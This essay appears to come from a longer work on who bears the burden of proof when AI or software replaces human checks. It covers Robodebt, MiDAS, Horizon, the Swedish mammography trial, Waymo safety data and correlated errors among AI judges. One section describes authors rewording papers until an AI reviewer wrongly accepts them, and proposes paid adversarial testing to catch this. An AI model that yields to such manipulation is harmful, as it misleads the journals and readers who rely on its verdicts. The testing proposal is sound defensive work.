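Thornton and Timmons looked for changes in the law and did not measure harm, so their list is only weak evidence that these repeals were safe. Kleiner and colleagues' study of nurse practitioners is better evidence because it measured outcomes and found no sign of harm from looser limits, in a field where harm would be serious. But the nurses still held a licence of their own, so we can infer little from the finding about removing licences altogether.

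### Why the failures are easier to remember

The four cases at the start of this section all ended in a stricter check, and a list selected by that outcome will mostly contain failures. Suppose that states relax 100 licences and four of the changes end in scandal. Everyone remembers those four, but hardly anyone remembers more than two of the other 96. Someone who remembers two would count four scandals in six cases, or 67%, although the true rate is 4%. A committee that used famous cases to judge the risk of replacing its referees would overestimate H and demand much more proof than it should.

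Starting from repeals instead of scandals gives a fairer sample. Of the eight repeals that Thornton and Timmons found, only that of Colorado's funeral home licensing is known to have led to a scandal of this size. But eight cases is a very small sample, and legislatures tend to abolish the licences that seem to matter least. Licensing egg candlers gave the public little protection in the first place, so the lack of a scandal after its repeal is almost no evidence about whether a medical board or a journal could be safely removed.

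Harm can also stay hidden. By May 2015, Hess had been selling stolen remains for about five years, and there may already have been bodies behind the hidden door in Pueblo. Thornton and Timmons published their list that month and mentioned no scandal in their account of Colorado's funeral homes, so a reader would reasonably have counted the repeal as harmless, 32 years after it happened. Finding no harm means little if nobody was inspecting. This is less of a problem when customers can notice the harm themselves, as with a stopped watch or a bad egg. A family cannot easily tell whose ashes are in an urn, and investors and journal readers face much the same difficulty.

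The return of a licence also doesn't prove that its absence did harm. In four of the eight cases, attempts to restore the licence began soon after the repeal. Thornton and Timmons attribute these attempts mainly to the occupations' lobbying power. They also describe what the economist William White calls a ratchet. A new licence usually exempts people already in the job, so their wages rise only gradually as fewer newcomers enter, whereas a repeal lets competitors in at once and wages fall quickly. Practitioners therefore have more reason to fight a repeal than they had to seek the licence.

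Colorado's funeral directors asked for their licence back in 1990 and 2007 and failed both times, although they had the same interest in it then as in 2023. Their self-interest explains why they kept asking, and the Penrose discovery probably explains much of why legislators finally agreed. In Alabama, barbers got their licence back without a comparable scandal, after an earlier bill had failed in 2000. What happened to customers is therefore better evidence of whether removing a check did harm than what the legislature did next.

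### What carries over to AI

In all four cases, people or markets took over from the old check. Patients chose a doctor, families chose an undertaker, and private certifiers competed for builders' business. Nobody tested these arrangements beforehand. New Zealand could have asked private certifiers to inspect houses with known defects before letting them compete with councils, but it did not. An AI reviewer is easier to test, because a journal can run it on old papers with planted errors while referees still make every decision. The history is therefore a good argument against replacing a check with something untested, but a much weaker one against using an AI that has passed a demanding trial.

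But a test of skill would not have exposed the worst problems. Hess knew how to run a funeral home, and many appraisers who inflated their valuations knew what the buildings were worth. The company that sells the software might worry about losing a client, as the auditors in Gujarat did, even if the software has no such incentive.

New Zealand's houses leaked in such large numbers partly because builders across the country used the same cladding details and the same untreated timber. AI reviewing could produce similarly correlated errors if hundreds of journals relied on one model, since a second journal using that model would not catch what the first had missed. A bad funeral director can harm hundreds of families, whereas a blind spot in a widely used model would affect every field that depended on it.

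Colorado's experience is most useful for deciding what to do after an AI has been adopted. Once Colorado dropped the licence, its supporters had to prove that dropping it did harm, and the state no longer kept the records they needed. An AI reviewer can log every decision it makes, but the log does not show which decisions were wrong. Someone would still have to check a sample of the accepted papers by hand, just as someone had to open the door in Pueblo. The journal should also decide, before it lets its referees go, how much evidence of failure would bring them back. Otherwise anyone who wants human referees again will have to prove the case against the AI.

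## When the burden falls on the person being judged

When an AI reviewer rejects a paper, the author usually cannot challenge the journal's use of AI. She can appeal, but she has to show that the AI was wrong about her paper. This burden is easy to confuse with the one that applies when the journal decides whether to adopt the system. The burden at adoption determines who loses if nobody can tell whether the system is good enough to use, while the burden in an individual case determines who loses if nobody can tell whether the system was right about that person.

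The burden of proving that a system works and the burden of proving an individual case can fall on different sides. A legislature could make a vendor prove that its fraud detector works and still make the benefits agency prove every accusation. An agency could also install an untested detector and treat its output as correct until somebody objects. An appeal deadline is enough to create that presumption, even if nobody openly chooses it. If a finding becomes final after 30 days without an appeal, silence counts as agreement, and the finding stands even though nobody had to prove that the detector works.

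A good trial result would not justify the presumption either. Suppose software checks 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 2,000 have committed fraud. If it flags 90% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants, it flags 1,800 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly. Only 27% of the people it flags have committed fraud. An agency might sensibly use this software to choose which files an official reads first, but it should not presume that any one flagged claimant is guilty.

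### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. But the law based each payment on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight.

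Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to contradict the income figure or automatically face a debt and potentially a 10% penalty, according to the Royal Commission's account, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. People had to find payslips and bank statements several years old, although the department could demand those documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring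 urgent reform* points out. On Hay and Spier's reasoning, the department should have carried the burden because it could get the evidence more easily.

A search for software bugs would not have found the error, because the computer calculated the averages correctly. The mistake was to treat an average as proof of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Starting cautiously did not help either. The scheme began as a pilot, according to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and the government expanded it in later budgets.

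Critics had attacked the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The government refunded about A$720 million and paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

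The Robodebt scheme may have lasted partly because successfully challenging one debt did little for anyone else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing first-instance tribunal decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and making sure senior officials hear about them. Without these steps, an agency can lose a case, cancel that one debt and keep using the same method.

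### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules that the agency had written. If an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the software made a finding of intentional fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant said that any false statement was unintentional.

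The software then sent the claimant a demand for the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent another demand. If that failed, it had the claimant's tax refunds intercepted. The agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit voluntarily, and in May 2014 a human examiner opened a fraud case. The agency sent a questionnaire to an online account that Cahoo had stopped reading because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so she was partly responsible for missing the questionnaire, but an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of fraud.

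A consulting firm, CSG, had given the agency better advice. It suggested that the software only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review, and that the questionnaire make clear that answering was not optional. The agency did neither. But even CSG's design favoured the software, because an examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A first review of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the full review reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of another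 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so the agency was wrong to infer intent and impose a penalty.

Investigators did better than the computer alone, but the comparison is rough because they may have received different kinds of cases. Staff could also apply the same rules as the software. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that involved staff, and 72% of those reversals concerned wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan had made much the same averaging mistake as Australia, even when staff took part.

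The full review covered only findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings, although an official who judged MiDAS by its appeals would have seen 93% of its findings go unchallenged. A presumption of correctness therefore hides the evidence against it, because most people never contest a wrong decision.

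Let H be the harm of penalising someone who did not commit fraud, and L the harm of letting a real fraudster go. Only 15% of the computer's own findings survived the review, so by the threshold formula, enforcing them unread makes sense only if H/(H + L) is below 0.15. The agency was therefore implicitly assuming that letting a fraudster go is more than 5.7 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. Few people would accept that ratio if somebody stated it openly.

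Michigan refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WXYZ, *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*). In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for due process violations. About 40,000 people could sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave it final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

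Cahoo's separate federal lawsuit was less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023, on FindLaw), an appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and several chances to appeal before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law made this inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Still, a right of appeal that few people use can protect the officials who run a system, even if it does little for the people accused.

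### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters run British Post Office branches, which use accounting software called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, meaning a branch had less money than the software calculated it should, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting.

Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had said that such a regime "would work fairly", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). The Post Office had supported the repeal.

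Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for a defendant to rebut the presumption is low in principle, and that the prosecution must then prove the computer's reliability to the criminal standard. The defendant therefore bears a burden of production, not of persuasion. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's errors. A subpostmaster who could not get those records, or pay an expert to interpret them, had no evidence to produce. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists reluctant disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among the barriers.

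Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute. The statute did not cover the roughly 100 cases that the benefits department brought against subpostmasters. A review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026 (Computer Weekly, 2026: *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*).

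The old rule might not have prevented all this. A responsible employee could satisfy section 69 with a signed certificate, and the Post Office would probably have found someone to sign. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. The presumption made it easier to convict subpostmasters, but the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew did at least as much damage.

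Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a consultation on changing the presumption. The consultation has closed, and the government that ran it left office in 2026. After a proposed amendment in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. As of late 2026 the presumption apparently still stands.

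### Can a mass system do without the presumption?

Each of these systems put the people it judged at a disadvantage that its designers had never justified. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) argues more generally that AI deployments "invert the burden of proof", because people must show that a system harmed them while vendors rarely have to show that it works fairly and reliably. It proposes five levels of evidence: laboratory tests, tests on past cases, an independent audit, a monitored field trial, and certification with continuing review. A tool that recommends products could stay near the lowest level, while one that decides welfare eligibility would need the field trial and then certification.

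Some people will object that this stifles innovation. The paper answers that medicines and aircraft already pass through stages, that the demands grow with the stakes, and that scandals also slow adoption. That answer is reasonable for MiDAS, where checking a few hundred findings by hand would have exposed the problem before the agency accused tens of thousands of people.

But the ladder mostly deals with the burden of proof when a system is adopted. Certification could even increase the burden on a claimant in each decision, because an official can tell her that the system passed its audit and so must be right about her. The imaginary fraud detector could legitimately pass an audit that required it to clear 95% of honest claimants, and most of its accusations would still be false.

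The best argument for placing the burden on the person being judged is that no institution can prove everything from scratch. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that presumptions keep almost all legal cases manageable, and that courts could not work properly without them. Phone records, bank statements and emails all come from computers. If prosecutors had to prove that each machine was working, trials for rape as well as fraud could take longer, as New Law Journal notes, and victims would bear much of the delay.

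Michigan's later experience also shows that weak or slow checking can do harm. During the pandemic, the state overpaid more than $6 billion on unemployment claims that it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). In December 2022, it had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claimants were presumably honest people who waited for money because nobody had decided their cases. Refusing to trust software therefore harms people too, although this does not vindicate MiDAS.

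Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what people are presuming. Presuming that the Australian tax office had a person's annual income right was fairly safe and saved everyone time, but it was never safe to infer from that figure what the person earned in a given fortnight. MiDAS likewise inferred intent from records that contained no information about it. A mass system can rely on routine records without treating every inference from them as true.

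Horizon is a harder case because the record itself was wrong. Computer Weekly reports that one proposal to the Ministry of Justice would have required anyone relying on electronic evidence to automatically provide enough detail to show that they manage their systems professionally. The operator would have to produce the evidence that only it holds, and the other side could then decide whether there was anything to challenge. This seems much better than section 69's certificate, and far cheaper than a full technical trial in every case.

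AI complicates the proposal somewhat. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the British consultation, argued that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. An AI reviewer that gives a sound paper three out of ten may be working as its makers intended, so the rejected author needs to know how often papers with that score turn out to be sound. Only the journal or the vendor can find that out.

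What happens while someone contests a decision also matters. The Robodebt commission recommended that the agency generally stop pursuing a debt during a review or dispute. A journal could do something similar with little harm by leaving a paper in the queue until an editor has heard the appeal. The problem is harder when software blocks a payment or a prescription, because waiting can do as much harm as a wrong refusal.

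### Refunds and human review instead of licences

Unlike the failures in Colorado's funeral homes and New Zealand's building trade, none of these failures brought back a stricter credential. The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982* barred fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy that a computer had identified. It also required the agency to have an employer's weekly wage figures before establishing fraud over unreported earnings. That moved part of the burden of production back to the agency, but officials needed no new qualification to make a finding.

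Australia's commission asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems, which is the closest any of the three cases came to a credential. Britain quashed convictions, paid compensation and began to reconsider its rule of evidence.

The claim that credentials return when a substitute fails is therefore too general. The type of error may explain the difference. Colorado and New Zealand let bad work through, so making entry harder was a natural response. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon led to false accusations, and the people accused wanted their money back and their names cleared. Another possible explanation is that the software in these three cases replaced work by ordinary officials, who had no licensing system to restore. A handful of famous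 cases can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, an AI reviewer that rejects good papers will mostly lead to demands for appeals and human editors, while an AI prescriber that harms patients is more likely to lead to stricter licensing.

The quality of human review also depends on the reviewer's independence, as the 44% reversal rate in Michigan suggests. The state's new law requires an employee to examine the facts and "independently determine" that a violation was intentional. An editor who opens a rejected paper for ten seconds and clicks "agree" would not meet that standard.

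## What would count as proof

MiDAS was easy to condemn once somebody checked its findings, because most of them were wrong. An AI that performs about as well as the people it would replace is much harder to judge. Its backers need evidence that distinguishes "as good" from "slightly worse", and the committee has to state in advance how much worse it would accept.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

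A trial of an AI can test one of three claims about the AI and its comparator. *Superiority* means the AI does better. *Equivalence* means the two differ by no more than a small amount in either direction. *Non-inferiority* means the AI is not worse by more than a small amount, though it may be better. That amount is the non-inferiority margin, and the investigators have to fix it before they see any results.

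No trial can show that a shortfall is exactly zero, because every result comes with a *confidence interval*, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose referees miss 30% of serious flaws, and a journal allows the AI's miss rate to be at most 3 percentage points higher. If the interval for the AI's miss rate runs from 2 points below the referees' to 2 points above, the AI is non-inferior. If it runs from 2 points below to 6 points above, the AI fails, even though it may be better than the referees.

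The choice of test therefore assigns the burden of proof. A conventional test for a difference starts from the assumption that the AI and the referees perform alike, so a vendor could "pass" by running a trial too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the AI is worse by at least the margin, so a vendor that runs a small trial fails because the confidence interval is too wide to rule that out.

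### The Swedish mammography trial

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. When only one radiologist read a mammogram, the AI replaced the second reader and assisted the first.

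The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The investigators allowed the rate with AI to be up to 1.2 times the rate without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper end of that interval was below 1.2.

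| Claim | Where the whole interval must lie | Result (0.65 to 1.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Below 1 | Not shown |
| Equivalence, with 20% either way | Between 0.80 and 1.20 | Not shown |
| Non-inferiority, with a 20% margin | Below 1.20 | Shown |

The two rates were also "not significantly different" (p = 0.41), but that alone would have been poor evidence. Suppose a trial a tenth of the size had found 8 interval cancers in the AI group and 9 in the other. The ratio would be almost the same and the difference would again not be significant, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 2.3, so the trial could not have ruled out that the AI doubled the number of missed cancers.

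The real trial passed narrowly, and would have failed with a margin of 15%. A 20% margin allows up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the observed difference as 21 fewer per 100,000, with an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. Whether a risk of 28 more is acceptable depends on what the AI saves. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, so a health service short of radiologists could defend a wider margin than one with plenty. H and L, the harms of false admission and false refusal, enter a trial's design through the choice of margin.

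Other results were better for the AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant difference. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Catching more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are harder to dismiss as harmless, because a woman or her doctor found each one after screening had missed it.

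None of this shows that a hospital could do without the remaining radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which counted as non-inferior. That result covers only cancers found at screening, not those that turned up later. The review averages the results of this trial, the Swedish one and a Korean study, but advises against using the average because the three were designed to answer different questions.

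### The choice of comparator

The Korean study took place in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. It found that AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8% over a single reader, so it provides little evidence on whether AI can replace the second reader in Sweden.

Changing the comparator can reverse the verdict on the same data. Suppose a very large trial finds that an AI misses 12% of lung tumours on chest X-rays. The average radiologist misses 15% and the best in the region misses 6%. A clinic with no radiologist misses every tumour, because nobody reads the X-rays. With a margin of 3 points, the AI is superior to the average radiologist, fails against the best one, and is far better than no service.

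As in Perlman's example of legal AI, the clinic could reasonably accept software that the hospital with the best radiologist should refuse. A regulator that issues one approval for the whole country has to choose a single comparator, which will be wrong for some places unless the approval is limited to those without a radiologist. Vendors have a reason to prefer the weakest comparator, and professional bodies to prefer the strongest, so the comparator, like the margin, should be agreed before the trial.

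### Rare harms

An AI that does well on average could still occasionally do something terrible. If it causes a certain harm with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To exclude a harm of 1 in 10,000, the backers need about 30,000 clean cases. If the harm occurs once, they need about 47,000 cases.

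The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the AI will handle in use and that somebody would notice the harm. A thousand families with no complaint about Sunset Mesa would have proved very little, because they might not have known about the harm. The rule also leaves out how often the existing institution causes the same harm. If doctors cause it in 1 case in 5,000, demanding proof that the AI causes it in no more than 1 in 10,000 holds the AI to a standard twice as strict.

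### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have had to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would have taken 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. The report concluded that test driving could not prove safety before the cars went on sale, and called for regulations that could change as evidence came in.

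Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has almost reached the first of these distances. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 it would have expected from human drivers over the same distance on similar roads. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so the data can support a firm conclusion about them sooner. The 95% figure combines the two, so it is weaker evidence about deaths alone.

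These are Waymo's figures for its own product, and they depend on some adjustments. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which would still support the conclusion. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with a different method. They reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates per million miles as 1.28 for Waymo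 and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Both studies compare the cars with human drivers as they are, including drunk and sleepy ones. Waymo explains that this measures the effect on the status quo. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter comparison, and Waymo uses one when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions. But nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate for such drivers. The results also apply only to the kind of driving the cars have done. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel on urban roads that are already mapped, and Waymo says that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

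Even so, this is far better evidence than exists for most AI systems, and it exists partly because the US road safety regulator makes companies report crashes. The regulator does not make them report mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, which publishes its own mileage. IIHS also warned that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

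### Concordance and outcomes

A wrongly accepted paper may go unnoticed, unlike a car crash, which leaves a damaged car and often a police report. The backers of an AI reviewer or prescriber therefore often measure concordance rather than errors. Utah's prescription pilot, for example, measures how often the AI and a human professional make the same decision.

Suppose a doctor makes the wrong yes-or-no decision in 10% of cases. A perfect AI would agree with that doctor 90% of the time, while an AI that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would agree 100% of the time. So above a certain point, higher concordance (the rate of agreement with doctors) can mean a worse system. Concordance also depends heavily on the easy cases. If doctors refuse 2 in every 100 prescription renewals, software that approved everything would have a concordance of 98% and would catch none of the dangerous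 ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, observed this distortion when they used one AI model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Measuring outcomes avoids this problem. The Swedish trial measured whether women later turned out to have cancer, rather than whether the AI agreed with radiologists. But interval cancers can take two years to appear, so an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women compared detection rates instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

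Measuring agreement is still useful early on, because disagreements show where to look. If an AI and a doctor disagree on 50 of 1,000 cases, a panel that does not know who made which decision can judge those 50. It should also judge a random sample of the other 950, to find mistakes that the AI and the doctor share. When the task is reviewing papers, the closest substitute for a known outcome is whether the reviewer catches errors planted in them.

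### Correlated error

A journal might plan to compensate for an imperfect AI reviewer by using three. If each misses 30% of flaws and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. But three copies of one model may all miss the same 30%, in which case the second and third add cost without catching any more flaws.

Different models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two judges. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

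p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both miss rates are 30%, the chance that both miss is 9% with no correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, it is 9% + 0.39 × 21%, or about 17%.

A correlation of 0.39 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation, adding more similar models could never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. By the same measure, human annotators were worth about 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, and some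 of the models' "errors" may have been different readings of an ambiguous sentence.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not reliably identify the correct answer.

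Buying the second reviewer from another company reduces shared mistakes less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies build them, so the problem could grow as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. In one version of the test, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model generally matters more than choosing an unrelated one.

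Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present both models with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check cannot catch models that reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

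Human referees share blind spots too, so a fair trial would compare the number of flaws that a whole human panel misses with the number that a whole AI panel misses. Neither number can be worked out from each reviewer's accuracy alone. A trial at one journal also can't show what would happen if a rejected author's next three journals all used the same model, which is a real concern because AI reviews are so similar to each other.

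### When people adapt to the test

Once an AI replaces human referees, authors can rewrite their papers to suit it, so a trial on papers written for human referees doesn't test the AI under the conditions it will face. Similarly, patients can learn which answers lead to a prescription. Trials of AI that reads mammograms don't have this problem, because a woman cannot alter her mammogram to suit the software.

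Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly accepts a flawed paper 5% of the time, and the paper's author can test 20 rewordings on a copy of the software. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rewordings of one paper are not really independent, but an author who learns from each score might do better than one who rewords at random.

Retesting for manipulation requires people who are trying to fool the software. A journal could pay researchers to try to get flawed papers accepted, giving them the same access to the software that authors will have. It would have to repeat the test as authors learn new ways to manipulate the software. Each round would need new papers, because a vendor can tune a model to a test it has seen, and old papers may already be in the training data. Between rounds, referees could check a random sample of accepted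 papers. If they found no manipulation in 300 papers, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1%.

### When the model changes

The most convincing kind of evidence takes the longest to collect, so by the time it is published it may apply to software that nobody uses any more. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the main result appeared in January 2026. That was enough time for a vendor to replace its model several times.

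Treating every update as a new product would be safe but often impossible. A clinic with 1,000 suitable cases a month would need 30 months to collect 30,000, and the next update would arrive before it finished. Freezing the model keeps the evidence valid, but it also keeps the model's known faults and denies patients any improvements in the newer version.

It takes less work to run both versions on the same stored cases. If they give the same answer on 29,700 out of 30,000, the old evidence about those answers still holds, and experts need to examine only the 300 that changed. This works best when somebody has checked how the stored cases turned out. It doesn't show how the new version handles kinds of cases missing from the store, or how easily people can manipulate the new version, so the test with determined authors has to start again.

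Each new version should still be compared with the original human baseline. If a vendor only has to show that each version is non-inferior to the last, within a relative margin of 20%, four updates could multiply the rate of missed cancers by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, without failing a test.

Waymo's 271 million miles span several years and presumably many versions of its software. Pooling the miles makes sense only if the updates have mostly made the cars safer, which crash rates for each period could confirm. A developer with a long record of harmless updates could reasonably ask for a lighter retest of the next one. A company that builds a prescribing system on another firm's language model has a weaker claim to a lighter retest, because it may not control, or even know, when that model changes. At the least, its contract should require notice of every update. The company should also pay for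 the retest, since it profits from the new version and can run the stored cases more cheaply than anyone else.

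## AI reviewers in scientific peer review

AI reviewers are fairly easy to compare with the people they might replace, because an AI can review a paper that human referees have already reviewed. Two papers from 2026 reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which Joachim Baumann and three colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all.

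The two papers tested different models on different tasks. King and Worthington measured the quality of an AI's comments on drafts, mainly in the social sciences. Baumann and colleagues studied machine-learning papers at a conference where each review includes a score that helps decide what gets published. Both papers could be right, because helping to improve a paper is a different task from helping to decide whether to publish it.

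### Claude against paid experts

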